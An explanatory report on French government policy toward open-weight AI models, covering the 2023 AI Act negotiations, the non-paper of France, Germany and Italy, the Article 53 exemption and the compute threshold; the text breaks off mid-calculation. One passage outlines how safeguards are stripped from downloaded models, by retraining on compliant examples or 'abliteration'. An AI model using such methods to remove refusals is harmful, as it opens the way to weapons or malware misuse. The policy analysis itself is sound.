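# French government policy on open AI models, from the EU AI Act negotiations to the Paris AI summit and after

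## What open models are and who makes French AI policy

French policy on open AI models concerns the conditions under which a company may publish a powerful AI model for anyone to download. This became a political issue in 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, the first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence. France tried to keep binding duties for the large models behind chatbots out of the Act. In February 2025 it hosted an international summit in Paris that prioritized innovation and open models over safety. By late 2026 it was signing calls for tests of the most advanced models while still defending their open publication. Throughout, French ministers have considered the interests of Mistral AI, a French company that publishes many of its models, and have wanted to depend less on American technology.

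### Weights, access and licences

A language model is a program that predicts text. It breaks a passage into fragments, turns them into numbers, and uses a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and they start out random. During training, a computer compares the model's predictions with real text, adjusts every weight slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this over trillions of fragments. The weights hold everything the model has learned. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* treats a model as three things: an architecture (the plan of the calculation), the parameters including the weights, and the code that runs it. The architecture and code are small and often public, while the training budget pays for producing the weights.

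A model's weights are also easy to copy. Mistral Large 4, the French company's flagship of October 2026, has about a trillion of them. Mistral offers a compressed version that stores each weight in four bits. It takes up somewhat more than 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Most people use the strongest models without having the weights. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests too. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that the developer of such a closed model keeps control after launch. It can change the model, restrict what users may do with it or shut it down, and it can monitor how each customer uses the service. An open-weight model is a published file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt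 and share. A model with a trillion weights needs several data-centre chips working together, so many users rent an open model from a hosting company. For them it looks much like any other API, but any host may offer the model, and the developer controls none of the hosts.

A model is open source in the strict sense, as the Open Source Initiative defines it, only if its developer releases the weights, the code that produced them and information about the training data, and lets anyone use, study, change and share the result. Someone who has only the weights can run and adjust the model but cannot check what it was trained on or rebuild it.

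Companies use the term "open source" more loosely. When Mistral published its Large 3 model in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits nearly any use, it called this "open-sourcing". The same day, Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, objected that Mistral had not released its training data, and called the practice "open-washing". On the strict definition, the objection is correct. Large 4 is even less open. According to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), its licence lets people use the model freely unless they sell hosting of it, and a restriction of that kind fails the open-source test even if the company releases its data. Both models are open-weight, but neither is open source. The distinction matters because the final AI Act has lighter rules for some open models, and somebody has to decide which ones qualify.

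### What a developer gives up

Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them. If Mistral deleted Large 4 from its download page, every copy already downloaded would still work.

Whoever holds the weights can also alter the model's safeguards. A chatbot refuses to help make a nerve agent because its developer trained it on examples of refusal, which changed the same weights as the rest of its training. Someone with the weights can retrain the model on examples of compliance. Another method, "abliteration", identifies the pattern of internal activity associated with refusal and subtracts it from the weights. A company can also filter requests and answers on its own servers, but those filters do not protect a copy running elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes removing safeguards from open-weight models as quick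 and cheap.

Users regularly talk closed models out of their refusals too. But a closed laboratory can patch the flaw once it learns of it, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a comparison of how the EU, the United States, China and Britain deal with open-weight models, concludes that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks these models pose. People dispute the evidence on how large those risks are.

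Buyers, however, like open weights because the developer loses control of them. A ministry that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send data to the supplier, and the supplier can't raise the price or cut off the service. Mistral makes this the selling point in its September 2026 funding announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, which says customers are "never locked into a single vendor's roadmap, pricing or availability". If developers could take back a published model, much of the danger would be removed, but so would much of the buyer's independence. It is hard to see how a government could reduce the danger without giving up some of that independence.

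A regulator can at any time order a company to change a model that runs on the company's own servers. For an open model, the useful time to act is before release, because a later order cannot reach copies that are already out. Large 4 shows what that opportunity might look like. Mistral offered the model only through an API from 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, so for 23 days it could still have withdrawn the model. Mistral presented the preview as a chance to collect feedback from developers and customers, but safety tests could run during the same period.

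### How an EU law comes about

France cannot settle these matters alone, because the EU makes the main rules. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law such as the AI Act. The proposal goes to the directly elected European Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 member states. Each works out its own version. Their negotiators then meet with the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to agree on a single text, which Parliament and Council must both approve.

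National governments shape EU laws through the Council. Diplomats from the member states do much of the work there, negotiating bills in working groups and specialised committees before ministers meet and reaching most decisions by consensus, according to a guide by the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne. If a law like the AI Act comes to a vote, it needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Blocking it takes at least four states with more than 35 percent of the population. France, Germany and Italy are home to nearly half of all EU citizens but would still need a fourth country to block a law. Even without one, the three can make consensus very hard to reach.

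The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and its draft regulated AI according to how it is used. The draft banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and imposed strict duties on a list of high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and border control. It left most other AI almost unregulated. A model that can write verse, screen job applicants and draft malware is hard to fit into this scheme because it has no single use. The Council therefore added provisions on general-purpose AI to its position in December 2022. In June 2023 Parliament added duties for "foundation models", then the term for large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The final law uses the term "general-purpose AI models" instead.

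Under a law about uses, the firm that sells a hiring tool is responsible for it. With this addition, the laboratory that trained the underlying model would also have duties, whatever its customers did with the model. Mistral had been founded seven weeks before Parliament voted.

### Who decides in Paris

The secretariat-general for European affairs (SGAE), which works under the prime minister, is meant to ensure that all French negotiators in Brussels defend the same position. Under *Décret n° 2005-1283* (2005), the decree that created it, the SGAE prepares the positions France takes in the EU institutions, coordinates the ministries and sends the government's instructions to French negotiators. The foreign minister keeps responsibility for common foreign and security policy. Lanore contrasts this with Germany, where the economy ministry coordinates European policy, and Italy, where the foreign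 ministry does, and adds that the head of the SGAE's predecessor was almost always also an adviser to the prime minister. The SGAE also helps coordinate the information members of the European Parliament receive about the government's negotiating positions, according to a ministerial answer to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. The members remain free to vote differently. An official French paper in an EU negotiation therefore represents, at least formally, the position of the whole government.

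The Élysée, the president's office, sets the political direction on subjects that the president takes up personally, and Emmanuel Macron has taken up AI. The French political science association AFSP describes the Élysée as politically strong but administratively weak, and the prime minister's office as the reverse. The president therefore needs ministries to carry out his announcements and often needs the prime minister to find the money. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced a further €655 million for AI in June 2026, as reported in franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026).

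The economy ministry, which also looks after French industry, has most of the day-to-day responsibility for AI policy. A junior minister there, the minister delegate, handles digital affairs. Jean-Noël Barrot held the post during the AI Act negotiations of 2023, Clara Chappaz at the time of the Paris summit, and Anne Le Hénanff in autumn 2026. Le Hénanff answered senators' questions on the government's AI strategy on 4 November, according to *Souveraineté et emplois* (Molierac, 2026), a report for the parliamentary channel Public Sénat.

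The state is also a customer, and the officials involved see an open model as something to install. Its digital directorate, DINUM, oversees a shared base of models and computing capacity for the ministries. The government is turning DINUM into a "reference authority" for AI in the administration under the name ARIANE. FW.MEDIA's *De la DINUM à ARIANE* (2026) puts public orders under the state's cloud strategy at more than €200 million, 88 percent of which benefits French suppliers by DINUM's own count. According to DINUM's *Pacte Numérique et IA*, Le Hénanff and David Amiel, the minister for public accounts, signed a pact with the French software industry in September 2026 to speed up the state's use of "sovereign" products.

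ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, is part of the secretariat-general for defence and national security, which reports to the prime minister. It protects the networks of the state and of critical operators such as power companies and hospitals. A downloadable model that finds flaws in software can help both ANSSI's defenders and the attackers they defend against.

### The companies and the laboratory

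Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023. Mensch had worked at Google DeepMind, and Lample and Lacroix at Meta. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. The investors included existing shareholders such as Bpifrance, the French public investment bank.

Three French entrepreneurs founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016. The company runs the website where developers, including Mistral, publish open models, and it has more than 18 million users, according to Taha (2026) in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*. The American chipmaker Nvidia is buying the company, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date.

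Kyutai is a non-profit laboratory in Paris. The French businessmen Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded it in November 2023 with about €300 million. It publishes its research and models openly, and its best-known work is Moshi, a voice model that converses in real time.

The people and institutions involved are closely connected. Niel and Schmidt had both invested in Mistral's first funding round that June, and the French state has an indirect stake in Mistral through Bpifrance. Mistral is the French company with the most to lose from strict rules on open models, so the stake gives ministers a motive to resist such rules. Their arguments may still be right, but this motive is a reason to look at what they signed as well as what they said.

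### The question of limits

A law can limit open models without banning them outright. It can require a developer to publish documentation along with the weights, test the model before release, or build in safeguards that are harder to strip out. It can also forbid open release above some level of capability. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, leans toward this last option. Its *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for standards that set clear thresholds for open release. The burden on developers varies greatly. Documentation takes a company like Mistral some staff time, while a capability threshold might one day stop it from publishing its best model. French governments have accepted some duties and fought others, but they have never said in general terms which limits on open general-purpose models they would accept.

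## June to November 2023: France opposes binding duties on foundation models

The dispute began with the version of the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023. The vote was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. By November the French government was refusing to accept that version's duties for foundation models.

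### What Parliament asked of developers

Parliament's definition of a foundation model set no numerical threshold, so it could cover a start-up's first model as well as OpenAI's GPT-4. In the text that the European Parliament (2024) published in the EU's Official Journal, a new Article 28b lists the developer's duties. Before putting a model on the market, the developer had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove
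- check the sources of its training data for suitability and bias
- test the model's performance, safety and cybersecurity, with independent experts taking part
- design the model so that its energy use could be measured, and reduce that use
- write technical documentation for the firms that build on the model, and keep it for ten years
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database

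Developers of models that generate text, images or sound also had to train them with safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used.

These duties applied to open models too. Parliament estimated that open-source software could add €65 billion to €95 billion to EU GDP, and it exempted most open-source AI components from the Act. But it withheld the exemption from foundation models, and Article 28b explicitly covers models under "free and open source licences". Under a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law, uploading open-source components to a public repository does not count as placing them on the market, which is the step that triggers the duties. A lawyer for Mistral could have argued from this that the duties didn't apply to models it released that way, but the articles of a law prevail over its recitals.

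Two of the duties were a poor fit for open models. A developer had to keep the model's safety and cybersecurity at an appropriate level "throughout its lifecycle", which it could not do for copies on other people's machines. It also had to train the model with safeguards that anyone who downloaded it could remove with further training. Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, under the Apache licence in September 2023, and said in the announcement that the chat version had no moderation mechanism.

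France had not always objected to rules for general-purpose AI. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), while France held the Council's presidency in the first half of 2022, the Council rewrote its draft to apply certain obligations to general-purpose AI that might end up in a high-risk use. The Czech presidency, which came next, wanted to apply all the high-risk obligations to such AI. These drafts still formally tied the duties to high-risk use, but almost any large language model could end up in one, so the French draft would have covered most of them.

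### The tiered scheme and the breakdown

Spain took over the presidency in July 2023 and had to find terms that both Parliament and the other governments could accept. For the trilogue of 24 October, it proposed three tiers of rules. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies, describes the first two as transparency requirements for every foundation model and additional requirements for "very capable" ones. The third tier covered general-purpose systems used on a large scale. According to Taylor Wessing, the negotiators came close to agreement that day.

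Spain then set out the details in a draft of 5 November, which had basic duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful, according to Kohn and van Neerven's *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (2023). Two days later Spain proposed that the Commission alone should investigate and enforce some of these duties. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), this plan would let the Commission demand access to a model. It would also require the Commission to use adversarial evaluations, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, for "high-impact" models.

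This was better for Mistral than Parliament's text, because its only published model had about seven billion parameters and was unlikely to be counted among the most capable. But Mistral meant to compete with OpenAI, so it would have expected to reach the upper tier eventually.

The talks broke down on Friday 10 November. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that France and Germany wanted the proposed rules for foundation models withdrawn. Parliament's side reportedly ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP that right after the meeting he would have given the Act a 0 to 10 percent chance. By the following Wednesday, his estimate was back to 50 percent. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called foundation models the most difficult of the open issues, which also included police use of remote biometric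 identification. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) traces the opposition to France, which then gained the support of Germany and Italy.

### The non-paper of 18 November

Eight days later the three governments circulated a non-paper, an informal position paper used in negotiations. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* calls their position a U-turn. The non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (Italy, France and Germany, 2023), is short and reads like a hasty draft. In it, the governments oppose "instoring un-tested norms". "Instoring", which is not an English word, looks a lot like the French *instaurer*, to introduce, so a French speaker may have written at least that sentence.

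The governments' main principle was that the law covers uses of AI "and not the technology as such". They believed the risks lie in what people do with AI systems, so they accepted legal rules for general-purpose AI *systems*, the finished products, but rejected them for the *models* inside. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) gives the example that the law would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model that powered it.

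For foundation models, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The term is unclear, because self-regulation is normally voluntary. The governments explained that every developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing its model, and that this was the mandatory part. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, which relies on a Reuters report, instead describes the commitments as voluntary and binding only on the companies that signed up.

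The codes "could follow" principles from the G7's Hiroshima process, under which the G7 countries had published a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI on 30 October. They could also follow Article 69 of the draft Act, which encouraged voluntary codes for AI outside the high-risk list. Under the G7 code, developers should look for risks and reduce them before and after release. A European code that copied it would have required much more than a model card, but the governments did not commit to copying it.

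The model card would have had to address "some level of transparency and security" and explain how the model works, its capabilities and its limits. As examples, the governments listed the number of parameters, the intended use and potential limitations, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming (attempts by testers to break the model's safeguards) for security assessment. They took these examples from existing industry practice, so a developer already following it would have had little to change. They did not mention independent experts, copyright summaries or energy use, all of which Parliament had included. Developers would have had to describe their tests, but the governments did not propose requiring models to pass them.

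A European "AI governance body" could help write guidelines and check the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the body should make suspected violations public.

Sanctions could come only after an observation period of unstated length, and only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements without correcting the breaches. The authorities would then have to complete an analysis and an impact assessment before any sanction. Because only transparency breaches could lead to sanctions, a developer that truthfully documented a dangerous model could not be sanctioned for it.

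The governments also opposed "a two-tier approach for foundation models", even though they wanted to protect small developers and tiers put most of the burden on the largest companies. According to The Decoder, their reason was that customers might trust smaller European providers less if only the big, mainly American ones had to follow the code. That was a reasonable commercial worry, but treating everyone alike, at the level that suited Mistral, also meant very light rules for OpenAI and Google.

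### What the proposal meant for open models

The non-paper doesn't mention open-source or open-weight models, and its one use of the word "openness" refers to digital markets. But it would have placed far fewer duties on their developers than Parliament's text. Under that text, Mistral would have had to assess risks, bring in independent experts, set up a quality management system and register its model before releasing the weights. Under the non-paper, it would have published a model card alongside them. Parliament had encouraged developers of smaller open-source components to publish such cards as good practice. France and its partners wanted to make the cards the only firm duty for every foundation model, open or closed.

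Open-source developers were prepared to accept duties that fitted the way they work. In a joint paper on the Act, EleutherAI, a non-profit group that trains open models, and others had asked for Parliament's Article 28b to be tailored, with proportional requirements and distinct treatment for open-source development. France instead argued for lighter rules across the board and, at least in the paper setting out its position, made no separate case for openness.

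The principle of regulating applications also leaves a larger gap for open models than for closed ones. If a firm builds a hiring tool on Mistral's model, the law can hold that firm responsible. If someone downloads the weights, removes the safeguards and writes malware at home, nobody has supplied an application, and Parliament's draft did not count private, non-professional users as deployers. Criminal law can deal with the malware writer afterwards, but the AI Act would have given no one a duty to prevent the malware from being written. With a closed model, a rule about applications can always apply to the company running the service. The governments promised that codes of conduct would ensure "the security of the foundation models against abuse", but the only firm requirement they proposed was the model card.

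### Why three large countries could not block the law

The non-paper carried weight because of who signed it. The population figures for Council votes in 2023 come from the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022):

| | Share of the EU | Population (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.59% | 83.20 |
| France | 15.16% | 67.84 |
| Italy | 13.32% | 59.61 |
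| The three together | 47.07% | 210.65 |
| The other 24 states | 52.93% | 236.88 |

A law needed the support of states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population, or about 290.9 million people. The 24 states other than France, Germany and Italy fell 54 million short. The three therefore far exceeded the population requirement for a blocking minority, which is more than 35 percent.

But they were one state short of the four needed for a blocking minority. If fewer than four states withhold their support, the majority counts as reached whatever the population figures, which prevents a few big countries from stopping everyone else. If these three had voted against the law and the other 24 in favour, it would have passed with the support of states containing only 53 percent of EU citizens. Any fourth state, even Malta with 0.12 percent of the EU's population, could have completed the blocking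 minority just by abstaining, since an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

Italy's support also mattered because France and Germany together had 33.75 percent of the EU's population, just under the 35 percent needed for a blocking minority. They would have needed two more states in any case, since a blocking minority requires at least four.

The three countries could probably have found a fourth. Before the non-paper appeared, Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* described "several Member States, including France and Germany" as opposed to the tiers. But the three did not need a fourth that month. If Spain, which held the presidency, had negotiated a deal against the three largest countries, the deal might have failed in the Council. Spain had little time to take that risk, because the last trilogue of the year was on 6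 December and Parliament faced elections in June 2024. France moved the Council's position most of the way to its own without a vote. On 27 November Spain told Parliament's negotiators that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

### Mistral and Cédric O

France and Germany argued that the proposed rules would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral, according to IAPP. Germany also had its own company to protect, Aleph Alpha, which had received funding from SAP and Bosch.

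Meyer reported that Mistral's lobbying was handled by Cédric O, a close ally of Macron who had been his minister for digital affairs until 2022. Meyer calls O a co-founder, but he was an adviser, not one of the three researchers who started the company. On 26 November, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on advanced AI, attacked this arrangement in an argument with O on X. Tegmark wrote that former officeholders "should not engage in political activities related to their former portfolio".

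Tegmark's complaint about propriety has some force. O had held the digital portfolio in the government his company now wanted to influence, and few start-ups have someone who knows the ministries that well. But this does not show that O produced the French position. Tegmark was also campaigning, for the other side, and many who had no connection with O wanted the same thing he did. The Hindu's *Businesses, tech groups warn EU against over-regulating AI foundation models* (2023) reported a warning from business and technology groups on 23 November that over-regulating foundation models could kill young companies or drive them out of Europe. A government that wanted a national AI champion could have reached this position without O's help, though he may well have made it firmer or brought it about sooner.

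### Who can repair a faulty model

The French argument had grounds beyond Mistral's interests. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, backed the non-paper, arguing that a model's size is not a measure of its risks and that a developer can neither foresee nor fully prevent the effects of applications that others build. Parliament had conceded part of this. One of its recitals describes the deployers of high-risk systems as "best placed to understand" how people will use them. In another, Parliament acknowledged that methods for outside audits of foundation models were still being developed, which gives some support to the governments' complaint about untested norms.

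But some faults arise during training, before any customer is involved. If a model has learned from its training data to rate women's job applications lower, a firm that builds a hiring tool on it through an API can test the results and perhaps filter them, but it cannot inspect the data or retrain the model. Parliament gave this "lack of control" as a reason for putting duties on the developer. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, adds that the non-paper would have moved the costs of compliance and liability from the biggest AI companies to thousands of public agencies and smaller firms. This is a good reply to the proposal's sponsors, who defended it as friendly to European business, because Europe had many more small companies using foundation models than developing them. The proposal did include external checks and sanctions, though weak and distant ones, so Bareis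 goes too far in claiming that it had none.

Neither side discussed how open weights change this argument. A firm that has downloaded a model can retrain it, so it can do more to correct bias than an API customer can, even if it still cannot see the training data. On this point France had a better case for open models than it made. But if a model can help someone build a weapon, only the developer can address that danger, and only before release, because the only person able to repair a downloaded copy may be the one who wants to misuse it.

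Outside experts mostly sided with Parliament. In an open letter of 26 November to Macron, Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni and German chancellor Olaf Scholz, experts called on governments to regulate AI instead of leaving it to the companies (Euronews 2023). Two days later, another group of AI experts warned the German government in a letter quoted by Bareis that people would regard the Act as "a historic failure" if it no longer covered foundation models. Germany's position mattered because without it, France and Italy had 28.48 percent of the population and would have needed at least two more states, with over 6.5 percent between them, to block the Act.

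Parliament's negotiators were angrier. An official there told Euractiv that the non-paper was "a declaration of war". Voss publicly rejected it, but pointed out that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for downstream firms, and that Parliament was asking for the same things.

At the technical meeting on 27 November, according to Agence Europe, the MEPs offered to accept a code of conduct if it came with some basic obligations, such as giving downstream companies the technical information they needed to comply with the Act. They still wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing for models that posed systemic risks, and a future AI Office might examine the documentation and evaluate the model itself. They would also consider exempting models used in fundamental research. Meyer reported that the Commission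 had drafted a compromise that dropped the term "foundation models" and required the makers of particularly powerful "general-purpose AI models" to document them and accept official monitoring. By then both sides were willing to accept documentation requirements, but they still disagreed about whether the law should require anything more of the most powerful models.

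## The AI Act compromise and its exemption for open models

The negotiators settled the dispute over foundation models in the 22-hour opening session of the last trilogue, which began on the afternoon of 6 December 2023. They wrote binding duties for general-purpose models into the law, against the wishes of France, Germany and Italy, but exempted the developers of most open models from some of those duties.

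### The December deal

Spain told Parliament on 27 November that it would not go beyond codes of conduct, but the next day it sent the EU governments a draft that included legal duties. The draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), would have required every developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate and document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Further duties would have applied to models with "systemic risk", mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations or offered to at least 10,000 business users in the EU.

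Spain also asked the governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. Earlier in November it had proposed abolishing such exemptions, according to Agence Europe. AI Business' *EU Reaches Deal on Historic AI Act* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, crediting the change to France, Germany and Italy, with "kudos" for "not giving up on open source models". The three governments may have argued for the exemption in meetings, but their non-paper did not mention open models. Spain's question seems to have been a request for a concession to Parliament, which had already exempted most other open-source components.

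In the final deal, reached shortly before midnight on 8 December, the negotiators lowered the threshold for systemic risk to 10^25 operations, a tenth of Spain's figure. In return, developers below it no longer had a separate duty to evaluate their models. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) describes a compromise document of 7 December that left open models with only a few duties, including a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, unless they posed a systemic risk. Agence Europe concluded that Parliament's approach to foundation models "seems to have prevailed".

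### France's reservations and its vote

Macron criticized the deal three days later at an event in Toulouse, saying it was a bad idea, according to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023). He said Europe was far behind the United States and China and risked regulating things it no longer invented, while Britain would have no such rules. He added that governments would have to revisit the law if it led Europe to lose its leading companies. ANSA (2024) reported that Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, replied in a January interview that the law would strengthen innovation and research and give companies legal certainty.

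The comparison with Britain was weaker than it sounded, because the Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market. A British or American competitor has the same duties when it sells in France. Mistral was still at a disadvantage because it could hardly stay out of the European market, while a foreign company could launch elsewhere first.

In January 2024 France tried to change the text. Belgium, which had taken over the Council presidency, presented the final version to governments on 24 January as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Negotiators had already settled the articles, so governments could still influence only the recitals. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in Euractiv that France tried to delay the ambassadors' vote and gather enough opposition to win concessions or reject the deal. According to Mangin's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions*, Paris and Berlin wanted to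 revisit the rules on general-purpose AI, and several delegations asked for clarification on open source.

The French government was divided. The economy ministry was critical of the deal, but the culture ministry wanted to protect authors and other rights holders, and the interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for the police. Germany announced its support on 30 January, after its liberal digital minister, Volker Wissing, was isolated in the coalition. Italy also decided not to oppose the law. France could no longer realistically block it, and on 2 February the 27 ambassadors approved the text unanimously.

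Foo reported for Reuters that France had dropped its opposition "after securing strict conditions", but the conditions were mild. The European Commission's *Statement of the Commission on the AI Act implementation work and cooperation* (2024) promised an expert group of national authorities, a flexible approach, and a template for the training-data summary that would balance trade secrets against the rights of copyright holders. It also said that when the Commission updated the parameters for general-purpose models, it would "take into account" that their performance was changing very fast. The statement named no new threshold and no date. Spain's November draft had already provided for the template and given the Commission the power to update the thresholds.

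France got more on trade secrets. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* credits Paris with getting business secrecy into a recital. The recital, quoted by Pinsent Masons, says the summary of training data should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and that a developer can list its main data collections and describe the rest in a narrative. A company can do that without revealing how it filtered or mixed its data. But the summary stayed compulsory. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) concluded that France had backed down both on copyright transparency and on the threshold, which France considered too low. The economy ministry said "we have been heard", but Open Future's account fits the documents better.

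When the Council adopted the Act in May 2024, France welcomed an "innovative text" but restated each of the Commission's promises in a statement printed in *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2024). *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reports that in January 2025 France urged the Commission to update the systemic-risk threshold by 2 August 2025. The threshold is still 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute.

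### Mistral turns to Microsoft

On 26 February 2024, less than four weeks after the vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would offer Mistral's models to its customers and give Mistral access to computing power in exchange, according to TIME's *Mistral AI*. On the same day, Mistral launched Mistral Large, its most capable model so far, without publishing the weights. Critics in the European Parliament complained that France had put the Act at risk for the sake of European independence, and that the company it was defending had now partnered with OpenAI's largest backer.

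The affair reached the French parliament within days. Mireille Clapot, a deputy from Macron's own party, asked the government what it thought of Mistral's "renoncement à l'open source" (abandonment of open source). Marina Ferrari, the secretary of state for digital affairs, answered that Mistral had combined open and commercial models from the start and that the partnership was good news for Europe. In the exchange, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle*, she also relayed Mistral's defence that it wanted to sell through many channels, which would give Europe a place in large models and make the market less concentrated.

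That defence of the company was reasonable. Mistral was less than a year old and needed chips and customers, Microsoft had plenty of both, and Mistral remained free to sell elsewhere. It also continued to publish weights, including those of Mixtral 8x22B in April. The complaint is more damaging to the French government's argument. Ministers had presented light rules as the way to keep a European company independent, but lighter rules would not have ended Mistral's dependence on American computing power, which had nothing to do with the AI Act. There is no sign that ministers knew about the deal when they negotiated in the autumn.

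The exemption for open models does little for a company that keeps its best model closed, as Mistral did with Mistral Large. It applies to each release separately, so a developer can have it for one model and not for the next.

### What Article 53 asks, and what open models escape

The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), calls a company that develops a model and puts it on the market a provider. Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties:

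- keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its testing, and hand it over when the authorities ask
- give firms that build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out of having their works mined for data
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training

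Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the provision, lists the conditions. The licence must be free and open-source and allow "access, usage, modification, and distribution", and the developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The developer must still meet both copyright duties and cooperate with the authorities. According to the recitals, the copyright duties remain because published weights do not reveal what data the developer trained on or whether it respected copyright.

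The exemption's test for openness is looser than the Open Source Initiative's because it does not require the developer to release the training data or code. Mistral Large 3 meets the licensing requirements because Apache 2.0 grants all the necessary permissions. The "open-washing" charge against Mistral does not affect the model's eligibility for the exemption.

In July 2025, the European Commission explained what it means by an open licence in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A developer loses the exemption if it charges for the model, limits it to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, imposes conditions on companies above a certain number of users, or makes people buy a separate licence for particular commercial uses. It may still ask for attribution and include narrow, proportionate terms that rule out dangerous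 uses.

These rules exclude several models that their makers present as open. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Mistral Large 2 came out in July 2024 under a licence for research and non-commercial use. Large 4 would probably fail too, because its licence reserves the right to sell hosting, which looks like requiring a separate licence for a particular commercial use. The exclusion doesn't make it illegal to publish these models, but their developers must write the same documentation as developers of closed models.

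The exemption therefore matters less than the argument over it might suggest. It saves developers some paperwork, much of which a careful developer would produce anyway. It also frees developers outside the EU from having to appoint a representative there, so American and Chinese laboratories gain slightly more than Mistral does.

The guidelines also settle which models and people the rules cover. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification is significant, which the Commission normally takes to mean that it used more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards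 takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it has none of a provider's duties, and the law relies on the original developer.

### Working out the threshold

For models above 10^25 operations the exemption ends. Article 51 presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses a systemic risk. A developer can estimate its training compute with a simple formula, which the Commission's guidelines also use:

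training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes. To make a prediction for each token, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations for each parameter.

Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion parameters and is "dense", which means that it uses all of them for every token. Each token therefore costs about 6 × 123 billion, or 738 billion, operations, and

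10^25 ÷ 738 billion ≈ 13.6 trillion tokens.

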